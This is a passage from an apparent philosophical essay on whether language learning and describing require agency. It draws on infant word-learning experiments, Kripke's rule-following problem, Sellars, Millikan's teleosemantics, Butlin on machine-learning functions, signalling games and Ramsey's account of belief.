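None of these networks acts, but the child who wore the camera did, and his actions affected what the network receives. The network is like the kitten in the gondola, whose views depended on where the other kitten walked. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions, attention and social engagement implicitly support some of their network's success. The recordings in this collection show children crawling, sitting, lying down and being held, according to *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), so the child was not always controlling the camera's view. But when a toddler picks up a ball and brings it close to his face, the ball fills the frame, and that is often when a parent names it.

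The child's agency also affected what caregivers said. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) describes the utterances as mostly simple instructions and descriptions from caregivers. Vong and colleagues' network learned "bucket" partly from the sentence "You want to pour that in the bucket?", which nobody would ask a listener that couldn't pour. If the farmers talked to the rooted being at all, they would have less reason to name things while it was looking at them.

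So the child-video studies don't show that a learner could do as well from data that no learner's actions had shaped, but other training data come closer to showing it. Lin and colleagues measured how closely speech or text matches pictures in several collections, on a scale from 0 to 1. By one of their measures, infants' video scored 0.012, instructional videos 0.193, and photographs with written captions 0.916. Their models trained on captioned photographs did nearly as well as a widely used model trained on a vast number of captioned images from the web. The much closer match between words and things in the captioned photographs came from people who looked at a picture and described it, not from a learner exploring its surroundings.

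On this evidence, the learner's own actions contribute better data, which other people can also supply. A learner without agency would still depend on the agency of others, since captions exist only because people wrote them, and the rooted being relies on farmers who say "rain" on purpose. A more direct test of what the learner's actions contribute would train the same network twice with speech from the same homes, once on video from a camera on the child's head and once on video from a camera fixed to the wall.

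### Infants who read the speaker

The strongest case against counting alone comes from experiments in which counting gives the wrong answer. In the early 1990s the psychologist Dare Baldwin waited until an infant was looking at one new toy, then looked into a bucket at a different one and said a new word, such as "toma". A learner that linked the word to the toy it was looking at would have chosen the first toy. Infants of about 18 months tended to look up, check where Baldwin was looking, and later choose the toy from the bucket as the "toma".

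In another experiment, Baldwin and colleagues had infants hear a new word just as they were looking at a new toy. For some infants the speaker sat nearby and was also looking at the toy, while for others the speaker was out of sight. The word and the toy coincided equally closely in both cases, but infants of 18 months and over reliably learned the word only when they could see the speaker looking at the toy.

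Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who holds that children learn words by working out what speakers intend, also studied cues other than gaze. In an experiment he ran with Michelle Barton, an adult told two-year-olds that she was going to find the "toma" and began taking objects out of containers. She frowned at some and put them back, then looked pleased with one and stopped. The children learned "toma" as the word for the last object, even though they had seen the rejected objects sooner after hearing the word. To do this, they had to recognize that the adult was searching for something and notice when she had found it.

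These experiments make it unlikely that older infants learn words only by counting how often each thing is in front of them when they hear a word. They don't rule out counting altogether, and children begin to connect some common words with things between 6 and 9 months, long before they pass tests like Baldwin's. Vong and Lake also point to studies in which children learned new words by overhearing speech they had not prompted, though usually when the words were relevant to what the child could see.

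### Being an agent and recognising one

The infants in Baldwin's and Tomasello's studies had to recognise an agent, but that doesn't mean they had to be agents themselves. The two requirements are easy to confuse because every human infant meets both.

A learner that only counts can meet part of the first requirement by treating the speaker's gaze as one more thing to count. In the scenes with the ball, cup and dog, suppose that the speaker looks at each thing while naming it, and that the learner gives a weight of 0.9 to the thing the speaker is looking at and 0.1 to the other. For "ball", the ball now gets 1.8 over two scenes, while the cup and the dog get 0.1 each. Dividing by the total of 2 gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which picks out the ball much more clearly than the earlier 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A program can follow a gaze in this sense if it has learned that people usually look at what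 they are naming. The rooted being could learn this too, by noticing over the years that farmers who say "tractor" tend to be facing one.

Tomasello's experiment demands more of the learner, who has to pick out the object that ended the search even though the adult also looked at every object she rejected. But an observer can see the signs of a goal. Someone who is searching keeps going when a container is empty, tries another, and stops after finding the right thing. An observer could learn to expect this without ever having searched for anything, much as Dummett's trees could learn the direction of causation.

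A critic can reply that seeing the pattern isn't the same as understanding that someone wants something, and that this understanding comes from wanting things oneself. Some evidence from infants supports this. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville and colleagues put Velcro mittens on three-month-olds, who are too young to grasp well, so that toys would stick to their hands. Infants who had played with the mittens then reacted to another person's reach as though it was aimed at a particular toy. Infants who watched the reach before trying the mittens did not. However, Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon reported in the same year that five-month-olds treated a box that moved by itself as having a goal, although no infant has ever moved as a box does. But these infants were old enough to have done plenty of reaching themselves.

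Humans may well come to see others as agents by acting themselves. Whether this is the only way may depend on whether "wanting", like "heavy", can be partly understood by watching others but fully understood only through first-hand experience. Partial understanding seems to be enough for learning "toma", since the learner only needs to know which object the search was for.

### What the infant's own acts add

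Other experiments concern what infants do themselves. Kelsey Lucca and Makeba Wilbourn reported in 2018 that 18-month-olds learned an object's name more readily if they had pointed at it before hearing the name than if they had reached for it or looked back and forth between it and the adult. The advantage disappeared when the adult named an object the infant hadn't pointed at. Katarina Begus and colleagues had earlier found that 16-month-olds also learned an object's function better when the adult demonstrated the object they had pointed at.

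These results are good evidence that infants help to choose what they learn, but weaker evidence that learning a name needs agency, because the infants who reached were also acting on purpose and still learned less well than those who pointed. Lucca and Wilbourn suggest that pointing reflects a readiness, and perhaps a desire, to learn. Readiness could matter without desire, because a system that takes in more at some times than at others would learn more from a name that came when it was ready, even if it had done nothing on purpose to prompt it.

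Patricia Kuhl's best-known experiment is about speech sounds, but people often cite it for language learning in general. In 2003, she and her colleagues had Mandarin speakers read to and play with nine-month-old American infants over twelve sessions. Afterwards, these infants could distinguish two Mandarin sounds better than a comparison group that had heard only English. Infants who got the same Mandarin material from video or audio recordings showed no measurable learning. The recordings contained the same kinds of sounds, so exposure alone wasn't enough for these infants.

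A live speaker differs from a recording partly because she responds to the child. In 2014, Sarah Roseberry and colleagues isolated the effect of this responsiveness by teaching new verbs to children between 24 and 30 months old. An adult taught some children in person and others over a live video call, while a third group watched a recording of a call with another child. Only the first two groups learned the verbs. The adult appeared on a screen in both the live call and the recording, but in the recording she smiled and paused in response to the other child.

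Here the child's own behaviour does seem to matter, because without it the speaker would have nothing to respond to. But that behaviour need not be purposeful, since parents respond even to a newborn's hiccups. If the farmers noticed when letters formed on the rooted being's bark, and said "Yes, rain!" or "No, that's the sprinkler", the being would have a responsive teacher without having tried to get one.

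Some philosophical work on artificial intelligence describes a machine roughly like this, called a PAL. It would perceive its surroundings and, by interacting with a person, learn and use attributive language, which ascribes features to things. The proposal assumes that such a machine could probably be built. The question is whether it would still lack common sense and tacit knowledge, and whether it would still have the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of working out what a change affects without checking everything one knows. These questions go beyond labelling, since a PAL could learn from correction to apply "red" correctly and still not know that a red door stays red when someone opens it.

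A PAL that learns by "interacting" may or may not be an agent, depending on the kind of interaction. If it outputs a label, a person corrects it and the correction adjusts its weights, then it is a classifier with a more attentive trainer. If it asks questions in order to reduce its uncertainty, it has something much more like a goal. The second machine would presumably learn faster because, like a child who points, it can ask about what it doesn't know.

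### Children who cannot speak or move normally

A child can learn to understand words without ever being able to speak. In 1962 the linguist Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had been unable to speak from birth but understood English. The boy carried out spoken instructions and answered questions about a story by nodding or shaking his head. Lenneberg used the case to argue against theories that children learn to understand by babbling, imitating and getting rewards for what they say, since the boy had never said a word.

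The boy lacked only speech and could still use his hands. Spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die, limits the body more. Children with type II can usually sit but never walk unaided. In 2002 Jechil Sieratzki and Bencie Woll reported that young children with type II were, if anything, ahead in their early language. They suggested that language may partly take the place of exploring on foot, because a child who cannot fetch a toy has a strong reason to learn to ask for it. If so, these children illustrate how much having aims can help a child learn language, even one who can move very little.

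Type I is more severe. Without treatment, children with it never sit, and many cannot speak intelligibly. Graziela Polido and colleagues used an eye tracker to test some of these children in 2017 and found that they had particular difficulty matching pairs of pictures. The difficulty may come from never handling objects, but these children also spend much of their lives attached to breathing equipment and see less of the world than other children do, so the cause is unclear.

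These cases are evidence against any view that a child has to speak, walk or handle things normally before words can mean anything to them. They don't show whether learning language requires agency, because these children, like the paralysed volunteers, still have aims. A child who cannot lift a hand can still want a toy, look at it until someone notices, and be upset when the wrong one arrives.

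It would also be difficult to find a child who had no agency. Lenneberg's boy showed what he understood by nodding, and children with type I show it by where they look, so the tests can only detect understanding in a child who answers on purpose. Recordings of brain activity might avoid this problem, since the brain reacts differently to a word that doesn't fit a picture whether or not the person is trying to respond. Such a recording could show that a child had connected "ball" with balls, but not that the child had never wanted a ball.

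## What makes a label right or wrong

When a child who has learned the word "red" calls an orange "red", we say that the child has made a mistake. It is harder to say what would count as a mistake for a learner that isn't trying to do anything. Suppose that trainers teach a parrot to say "red" to red cards by giving it a nut each time. In dim light, it says "red" to an orange card. The trainers wanted silence, but the parrot did what its training had disposed it to do in that light. The philosopher Robert Brandom uses a parrot like this one to argue that responding reliably to red things isn't enough for describing them as red.

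A thermometer responds reliably too. If its glass tube slips against the scale, it will read 30 degrees in a room at 20, and people will call the reading wrong because they use thermometers to measure temperature. Without those people, there would only be a column of liquid at a certain height, which is neither true nor false. The same problem arises when a farmer turns on a sprinkler and "rain" appears on the rooted being's bark. The label is a mistake only if something determines that the word ought to match rain and not sprinkler water.

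### Why dispositions seem not to fix a standard

The simplest proposal is that a word means whatever the being is disposed to apply it to, but this would make every mistake a correct use of a word with a slightly different meaning. The being is disposed to show "rain" for sprinklers as well, so its word would mean "rain or sprinkler water" and the label would be correct. One could count only what the being does in good conditions, when it can see the clouds as well as feel the drops. But it is hard to say which conditions are good without defining them as those in which the being labels things correctly.

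Saul Kripke pressed a more general version of the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Philosophers attribute the argument to "Kripke's Wittgenstein" because they disagree about whether Wittgenstein himself held it. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" for a different operation, called quaddition:

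x quus y = x + y if both numbers are lower than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits both operations, so perhaps they should answer 5 if they want to go on using "plus" as before. Kripke admits this is a wild idea, but it isn't logically impossible. The sceptic grants that the person's memory is faultless and asks what fact about them makes 125 the right answer.

Kripke raised two objections to the reply that the person meant addition because they were always disposed to answer 125. First, people live for a limited time and can take in numbers only up to a certain size, so they have no disposition to add numbers that would take more than a lifetime to read. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it gives 5 only for those numbers, and then nothing the person would do distinguishes it from addition. Second, what someone is disposed to answer doesn't settle what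 they should answer, which was the question. Someone who regularly forgets to carry the one is disposed to give wrong answers, but we don't conclude that they mean some other operation by "plus" that makes those answers right.

The argument also applies to words for what people perceive. If "red" meant red until the end of the century and blue afterwards, the rooted being's record so far would still fit that meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers accept that whatever gives a word its meaning must determine which uses are correct, but they disagree about whether it must also determine what speakers ought to say.

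The problem also arises for beings with agency. An adult can say that they intended "plus" to mean addition, but an intention also has content, and the sceptic can ask what makes it an intention to add rather than to quadd. Some philosophers answer that meaning addition is a basic fact about a person that needs no explanation. Anyone who wants an explanation has to find something besides the intention, and the rooted being might have that too.

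### Following a rule and merely conforming to it

A visitor who happens to be quiet in a library conforms to the rule of silence. Another visitor, who keeps quiet because of the sign on the wall, follows the rule. The difference seems to be that the second visitor is trying to comply. This suggests a short argument that language needs agency:

1. Using a word meaningfully is following a rule for its use.
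2. Following a rule, as opposed to conforming to it, involves trying to comply with it.
3. Only an agent can try to do anything.
4. So only an agent can use a word meaningfully.

Some of Kripke's readers take him to make a demand of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an "agential requirement", meaning that a speaker's use of a word can't be an unjustified leap in the dark. It quotes Olivia Sultanescu and Claudine Verheggen, who write that "the meaningful use of words must be revealed as intentional". The rooted being fails this test no matter how accurate its labels are, because the letters form on its bark whether or not it has a reason to produce them.

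But the second premise looks too strong. A learner can try to comply with a rule for "red" only by having the rule in mind, and the rule is something like "call red things 'red'". A learner who can think that already has the concept of red, and perhaps a language to think it in. If every word required this, nobody could learn a first one. Fluent speakers also don't usually try to comply with anything when they call a tomato red. Wittgenstein himself wrote that when he follows a rule, he doesn't choose but follows it blindly.

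A fluent speaker who calls an orange "red" in bad light will notice the mistake and correct it, while the parrot waits for its nut. This is a real difference between them, but it isn't clearly a difference in agency, because the being could also correct a label without trying to. Its bark might show "rain", and then, as the being took in the blue sky and the farmer at the tap, the word might fade and "water" form instead.

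Kripke's Wittgenstein gives a different answer, which looks at the community instead of the speaker. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he holds that we can judge that someone means green by "green" if we observe that her use of the word agrees with ours. The rooted being would pass this test for "rain". When it occasionally called a sprinkler "rain", its neighbours' use of the word would show that it was mistaken. But the parrot mostly agrees with its trainers about red cards too, so agreement in use doesn't explain why a describer is more than a well-trained responder.

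### Sellars on what ought to be and what people ought to do

In "Language as Thought and as Communication" (1969), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars looked for something between following a rule and happening to conform to it. He began with the problem that if learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, the learner would need a prior language to understand those rules, another to understand the rules of that one, and so on.

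Sellars responded by distinguishing two kinds of rule. A rule of action specifies what someone ought to do in certain circumstances, such as taking in the washing when it rains. To follow it, a person has to recognise rain and know what taking in the washing is. A rule of criticism sets out how things ought to be. Sellars's example is that a clock's chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. Chimes can't understand quarter hours or obey a rule, but the rule still makes sense because only the people who judge the clock by it need to understand it.

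Rules of criticism also apply to people. People ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved, although no one can simply feel it on request. Sellars thought the basic rules for descriptive words were of this kind. Speakers ought to be disposed to say "This is red" when faced with a red object in good light. A child can satisfy this rule before understanding it, and can also fall short of it, so the rule provides the standard that the child's dispositions could not.

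Sellars then argued that a rule about what ought to be implies a rule about what someone ought to do. If the chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, then, other things being equal, somebody ought to see that they do. If children ought to respond to red things with "red", their parents ought to bring this about by repeating the word, praising correct uses and correcting wrong ones. To act on these rules, the parents need the concepts that the child still lacks. The child's words come to fit red things because the parents follow their rules, so the fit is no accident, even though the child isn't following a rule. Later the child learns to understand the rules and can train someone else.

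*Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition* (O'Shea, 2018) applies this account to words that people use in direct response to what they perceive. These words are awkward for inferentialism, which explains a word's meaning by the inferences it allows, because nobody infers that a tomato is red. Sellars held that a speaker needs the inferences too. Someone who means red by "red" ought to be ready to go from "red" to "coloured", and to give up "red" on accepting "green all over". The parrot does neither, but the rooted being could do both, since for Sellars these transitions too ought to happen in a speaker but needn't be done on purpose. The rooted being could therefore go from perception to words and from some words to others, but not from words to action, as in going from "I'll take in the washing now" to taking it in.

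Sellars therefore allows that one learner could lack agency, but on his account the whole community could not. Suppose a field has no farmers, and a hundred rooted beings there show "rain" on their bark whenever it rains. If one showed it in sunshine, it would differ from the rest, but it would not have failed to do something it ought to have done, and neither would the others, because none of them can act. For Sellars, there are no rules of criticism without rules of action, so the odd one out would not have broken a rule of criticism either. If farmers had trained one of these beings before they died, its label could still be wrong, much as a clock in an abandoned house can still be slow.

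The comparison with the clock also points to a weakness in Sellars's account. He explains how others can hold the being to a standard, but we can hold a clock to a standard too, and nobody thinks the clock has a false opinion about the time. Sellars can rightly say that the being makes many more of the transitions that language involves than a clock does, but the standard still belongs to its trainers. Donald Davidson would ask for more, because he thought that a believer needs the idea of error. In an earlier paper, Sellars had discussed natural selection, which could do some of a trainer's work without following any rules. His example was the dance with which bees indicate where nectar is. No bee intends the dance to have its pattern, but the pattern still explains why bees dance as they do, since natural selection favoured it.

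### Functions without intentions

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) bases a general account of error on this kind of selection. She uses "proper function", another name for a selected function, to mean roughly what earlier things of a type did that explains why the type still exists. By this standard, a heart that doesn't pump is defective, whatever anyone wants from it.

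A mechanism's proper function can differ from what it usually does. Millikan points out that people blink whenever something comes too close to the eye. Only a few of these blinks keep anything out, but the reflex survives because of those few. This distinction allows her account to avoid the problem with dispositions. The being could show "rain" for sprinklers every morning and be wrong each time, provided that its tendency to show the word exists because of the times when it matched rain.

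Millikan answered Kripke directly in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). A male hoverfly catches a female by turning according to how fast her image crosses his eye, and the relation between the speed and the turn is a simple rule that no fly has ever thought about. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe an altered version, the "quoverfly" rule, which gives the same turns except that the fly should destroy itself if the image moves at certain speeds that have never occurred. Both rules fit every past successful chase, but Millikan replies that fitting the quoverfly rule isn't why the flies' ancestors caught females. The suggestion is that, similarly, people's capacity to add isn't for quaddition.

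This deals well with made-up exceptions, because a clause about speeds that never occurred can't have helped any fly. It deals less well with two features that occurred together. A frog snaps at small dark things that move, and in its ancestors' ponds these were nearly always flies. A state of the frog's eye and brain sets off the snap, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether that state means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". If it means "small dark moving thing", a frog that snaps at a rolling pellet has made no mistake.

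Millikan answers by looking at whatever uses the sign, often called its consumer. The frog's tongue and stomach use the signal from its eyes. Snapping has fed frogs only when there was food in front of them, so the signal's truth condition is that there is food there. In Millikan's human example, a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help someone stay dry only if there is an umbrella in the closet, so the belief's truth depends on whether one is there. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* states the general idea in terms of the producer of a descriptive sign, whose function is to make a sign that matches a state of affairs, so that the consumer can do its own job when that state of affairs obtains.

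The account also has to cover new sentences, such as "There is a tractor in the duck pond", which nobody has selected. Millikan compares new representations with a chameleon's colours. A mechanism in the skin has the function of matching the animal to its background, so a particular shade has the function of concealing the animal even if no chameleon has ever been that shade. A mechanism that produces signs can likewise give a new sign a function. Words also have functions of their own because speakers and hearers keep reproducing them. Speakers repeat words that have had the effects they wanted, and hearers keep responding in the usual way because this gives them useful knowledge often enough.

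The letters on the being's bark are copies of the farmers' word, so they may inherit its function, as a photocopy of a warning sign can still warn people. The parrot's "red" may also inherit a function. If so, when the parrot says "red" to an orange card, we could reasonably say that it has produced a false description, without claiming that it has a false belief or has told anyone anything. A critic could reply that the parrot repeats the word because of the nuts, not because of what the word does for hearers, and that its "red" therefore might not inherit the function.

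Selected functions also depend on history. A being assembled by accident last night, with all its links between words and things already in place, would have no selected functions, because nothing in its past favoured those links. If only a selected function could make its labels wrong, it couldn't mislabel a sprinkler, although a physically identical being with the right history could. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, but Millikan accepts it. A comparison with money makes her position more plausible, since few people are puzzled that an exact copy of a banknote would not be money if it had formed by chance.

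### Whether training gives a machine's labels a function

Image classifiers are a real case of labelling without aims. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, published in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022), Patrick Butlin argues that training resembles natural selection closely enough to give parts of a machine functions. Natural selection keeps traits whose effects help organisms to reproduce. Training keeps combinations of weights whose effects are right and changes the others. In both cases, a feature's function is to do whatever caused the process to keep it.

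Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows Nicholas Shea, who counts natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of functions because they are how complex systems come to produce results reliably. No such process produced the leak. Butlin adds that learning procedures themselves have functions, which they get from evolution or from their designers.

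Butlin's main example is AlexNet, a classifier from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, a pattern of activity came to cause the output "panda" because it occurred with pictures of pandas. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that this sort of learning produces action, as when a bird learns to peck at red pellets because an inner state occurs with them and pecking brings food. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, but Butlin argues that they are too weak to define agency, because AlexNet has functions and no goals.

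According to Butlin, a system gets goals when its learning is sensitive to how one output can pave the way for later success. This happens in reinforcement learning, in which a system receives rewards and its outputs affect what it encounters next. One common method stores an estimate Q of how much reward will follow from taking action a in situation s, and after each action moves the estimate in the direction of an error:

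error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, γ is a number that discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose picking up a key earns nothing but leads to a locked door, and the system already expects 10 points for opening the door. With γ = 0.9 and an estimate of 0 for picking up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for picking up the key rises. The system learns to pick up keys because doing so leads to later rewards. AlexNet can't learn anything like this, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

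If Butlin is right, labels can have a function in a system that isn't an agent. When AlexNet outputs "bear" for a panda, its weights fail to do what training kept them for. It is less clear exactly what training kept them for. The sceptic's question about quaddition arises in a practical form with Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of cats with elephant skin. In the ordinary photographs used for training, cat shape and cat texture nearly always appeared together, so the training fits both "cat means cat-shaped" and "cat means cat-textured". An output of "elephant" is a mistake on the first reading and correct on the second.

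Butlin says he isn't concerned with representation, and his account of functions doesn't settle which reading is right. Millikan's idea of a consumer helps here. Someone searching a photo collection for cats wants animals and has no use for elephant skin, so for them "elephant" is the wrong label. Nothing inside AlexNet uses the label in this way. During training, all that matters is whether the output matches the label people gave. If people had labelled foxes "dog" by mistake, training would have favoured "dog" for foxes. Outputting "dog" for a new fox would then be a success by the standard of training but an error for anyone looking for foxes. Training sets a standard for the classifier's labels, but what the labels are about seems to depend on the people who supply and use them.

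### Signals that come to mean something

The classifier depends on people who already have words. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis described a simpler case, in which signals get their meaning without relying on an existing language. His signalling game has two players, a sender and a receiver. The world is in one of two equally likely states. The sender sees which state it is and sends signal A or B. The receiver sees only the signal and does either act 1, which suits state 1, or act 2, which suits state 2. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the act suits the state, and 0 otherwise.

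If the sender uses A for one state and B for the other, and the receiver responds accordingly, they succeed every time. There are two ways to do this because A could stand for either state. If the sender ignores the state or the receiver ignores the signal, they succeed half the time on average. If both distinguish the two cases but the receiver has the signals reversed, they always fail. Nothing about A makes it a better signal than B for state 1. Lewis wanted this because he was explaining how a word's meaning could be conventional even if nobody had ever agreed on it in words.

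Lewis's players were rational agents with expectations about each other. Brian Skyrms showed in *Signals* (2010) and earlier work that much simpler players can learn to signal. In his version, the sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball for act 1 and one for act 2. Each player chooses by drawing a ball at random from the relevant urn. Both then put back the ball they drew and, if they succeeded, add another of the same kind.

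At first every choice is a coin toss, so the chance of success is 1/2 in either state. If the first round succeeds in state 1, with signal A and act 1, two of the four urns change.

| Urn | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sender, state 1 | 1 A, 1 B | 2 A, 1 B |
| Sender, state 2 | 1 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B |
| Receiver, signal A | 1 act 1, 1 act 2 | 2 act 1, 1 act 2 |
| Receiver, signal B | 1 act 1, 1 act 2 | 1 act 1, 1 act 2 |

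If state 1 comes up again, the players can succeed through either signal. The sender draws A with a chance of 2/3, after which the receiver draws act 1 with a chance of 2/3. The sender draws B with a chance of 1/3, after which the chance of act 1 is still 1/2. The total is

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 4/9 + 1/6 = 11/18

or about 0.61. In state 2 the players now do slightly worse. The sender still sends A half the time, and A now tends to produce the wrong act, so the chance of success is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, or about 0.42. Averaged over both states it is 37/72, barely better than a coin toss. But when the players do succeed in state 2, they are now more likely to have used B than A, by 3 to 2, and each such success adds B balls to the urn for state 2. In this way the signals gradually divide the states between them. In 2009 Raffaele Argiento and colleagues proved that, with two equally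 likely states, urn learners like these reach perfect signalling in the long run with probability 1. If one state is much more common than the other, they can get stuck with a receiver that always does the act for the common state.

Skyrms measures what a signal says about a state by how much it changes the state's probability. Before any signal, the probability of state 1 is 0.5. Once signalling is perfect, A makes it 1, and the information that A carries is

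log2(1 / 0.5) = log2 2 = 1 bit

which is the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. At the start of the game A carries no information, because it leaves the probability at 0.5. After the single success it raises the probability of state 1 only to 4/7, and averaged over the two states that is about 0.015 bits.

If the payoffs are changed so that both players get 1 whatever the receiver does, the players add balls after every round, and early accidents still build up. The sender's two urns are almost certain to settle on different proportions. The sender might come to draw A in 70% of the rounds in state 1 and 40% of those in state 2, for example, and A would then carry some information about the state. But A was not selected *for* going with state 1, because the players would have added their balls whether it did or not, so drawing B in state 1 is not an error.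 Smoke carries the same kind of information about fire. To be capable of being wrong, a signal also needs a history in which it mattered how someone or something responded to it.

It mattered in the original game, but the players there were hardly agents. Butlin discusses systems that learn which of several levers gives the most reward, and argues that they are generally not agents because their choices don't change the situation they face next. The urn learners' choices don't either, since each new state is random. So the second half of Sellars's result looks too strong. A community with no agents could still have signals that can be correct or incorrect, as long as its members respond to the signals and success reinforces some responses over others. The field of a hundred rooted beings doesn't meet this condition, because none of them does anything when "rain" appears on a neighbour's bark.

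### Signals that describe and direct at once

A signal in Lewis's game could mean "It is state 1" or "Do act 1". Once signalling is perfect, A carries 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the act. Millikan thinks that the simplest signals in nature are like this. She starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that one list of groceries could serve either for shopping or as an inventory. If the list and the bag don't match, the bag's contents are wrong when the list is for shopping, and the list is wrong when it is an inventory. Orders and desires work like the shopping list, while descriptions and beliefs work like the inventory.

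A hen's food call both directs and describes. Hens have kept making it because chicks came and ate, so it directs chicks to come. It has helped chicks only when there was food, so it also describes the place as having food. The chick runs in direct response to the call, without first forming the belief that there is food, consulting its desire to eat and working out what to do. Millikan calls such signs pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She includes the bee dance because it indicates both where the nectar is and where to fly.

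Millikan argues that a sign that both describes and directs is more primitive than a pure description or a pure order, and isn't the two joined together. A purely descriptive sign is useless until it is combined with a goal. Knowing that there is an umbrella in the closet doesn't help someone who doesn't mind getting wet and has no other use for an umbrella. An animal that uses pure descriptions therefore needs goals and practical inference, which is the ability to combine a fact with a goal to work out what to do. On this view, purely descriptive language develops late and depends on agents.

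This may be the best argument for a link between describing and agency, but it places the agency in whoever uses the description. The hen makes the call and the chicks use it. If the rooted being's bark shows "rain", one farmer may take in the washing while another leaves the seedlings outside to be watered. The word is a description of the weather rather than an instruction because the farmers have various goals to combine it with, and the being needn't have any.

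Two objections concern the directive half of these signals. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if Millikan's general theory is right and simple signs both describe and direct, then every representation must do both, including those she regards as purely descriptive. A theory might have this result if it finds meaning only where a consumer uses a sign to do something. But "There was a drought in 1540" doesn't seem to direct anyone to do anything, so some will take the result as a reason to doubt the theory. Ward (2026) argues that philosophers attribute directive representations too freely. On Ward's account, a state directs only if it helps to explain how a system reaches a particular outcome in varying conditions, in a way that can be separated from any particular behaviour. The hen's call, which according to Millikan produces just one behaviour, might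 not qualify. In that case the simplest signals wouldn't direct, and Millikan would have to revise her account of how pure description came later.

Millikan's argument also assumes that descriptions are useful because of their effects on action. This is reasonable for evolution, because knowledge that never affects what an animal does will rarely help it survive. But training can favour a state for other reasons. Suppose training strengthens the rooted being's inner state for rain each time the state helps it correctly predict that the ground will soon be wet. The part that makes the predictions is a consumer, and it gets them right only if rain is falling when the state occurs. So the state has a truth condition, and can be wrong when the sprinkler is on, even though it doesn't combine with a goal. Artiga might point out that the state still works as an instruction to predict wet ground.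 But the being needn't make that prediction on purpose, any more than a person expects a sneeze on purpose.

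## Whether describing requires beliefs, and beliefs require aims

A parrot that says "red" to an orange card may have produced a false description without believing anything false. A farmer who looks out of the window and says "It's raining" normally believes that it is. If the rooted being is to describe the weather as the farmer does, it seems to need beliefs too. One argument for thinking that it can't have any runs as follows:

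1. To describe something sincerely is to express a belief about it.
2. A belief is a state that combines with desires to produce action.
3. A being that could not act would have no states of that kind.
4. So a being that could not act would have no beliefs to express, and could not describe anything sincerely.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that beliefs require aims, which has considerable support in how people ordinarily predict each other's behavior. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party, so anyone who knows this will expect him to stay away. If he had wanted to see her, the same belief would have led him to go.

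### Belief as readiness to act

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey gave an early version of the premise in "Facts and Propositions" (1927). He wrote that we can say a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar to be poisonous and mean only that it avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous and not otherwise, so the chicken's belief is true if they are poisonous. Ramsey then put this kind of belief aside because he was more interested in beliefs that people express in words.

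In "Truth and Probability", written a year earlier, he used action to measure how strongly someone believes something. Suppose a traveller at a crossroads thinks that the left-hand road is probably the right one, and sees a man in a field who would know. The further the traveller is willing to walk to ask him, the less sure the traveller must be. Let r be the value of reaching the right place, w the value of reaching the wrong one, and c the cost of the longest walk that would still seem worth it. At that distance asking and not asking are equally good, so

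r − c = p × r + (1 − p) × w

where p is the traveller's degree of belief that the left-hand road is right. Rearranging gives

p = 1 − c ÷ (r − w)

If the right place is worth 10, the wrong place is worth 0, and the longest worthwhile walk has a disadvantage of 2, then p is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

The rooted being will never cross a field to ask someone a question, so this method can't measure its confidence that it is raining. That might only be a limit of the method. We could instead measure how much contrary evidence it takes before the word "rain" fades from the bark.

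Ramsey didn't think a belief must lead to action. He compared it with arsenic, which is poisonous even if nobody swallows it, because it would kill anyone who did. In *Inquiry* (1984), the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker used the same idea to define desire and belief. He defined desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. He defined believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true.

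Each definition mentions the other state, so, as Stalnaker recognised, the same behaviour can fit different pairs of beliefs and desires. A man who walks out into a downpour without a coat may want to stay dry and believe that the sky is clear, or he may want to get wet and believe that it is raining. Stalnaker therefore added that beliefs tend to vary with the facts they are about, at least when conditions are good. The rooted being meets this requirement as well as anyone does, because its inner state for rain comes and goes with the rain, but it does not meet the part of the definition about action.

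### A rat that avoids poisoned food

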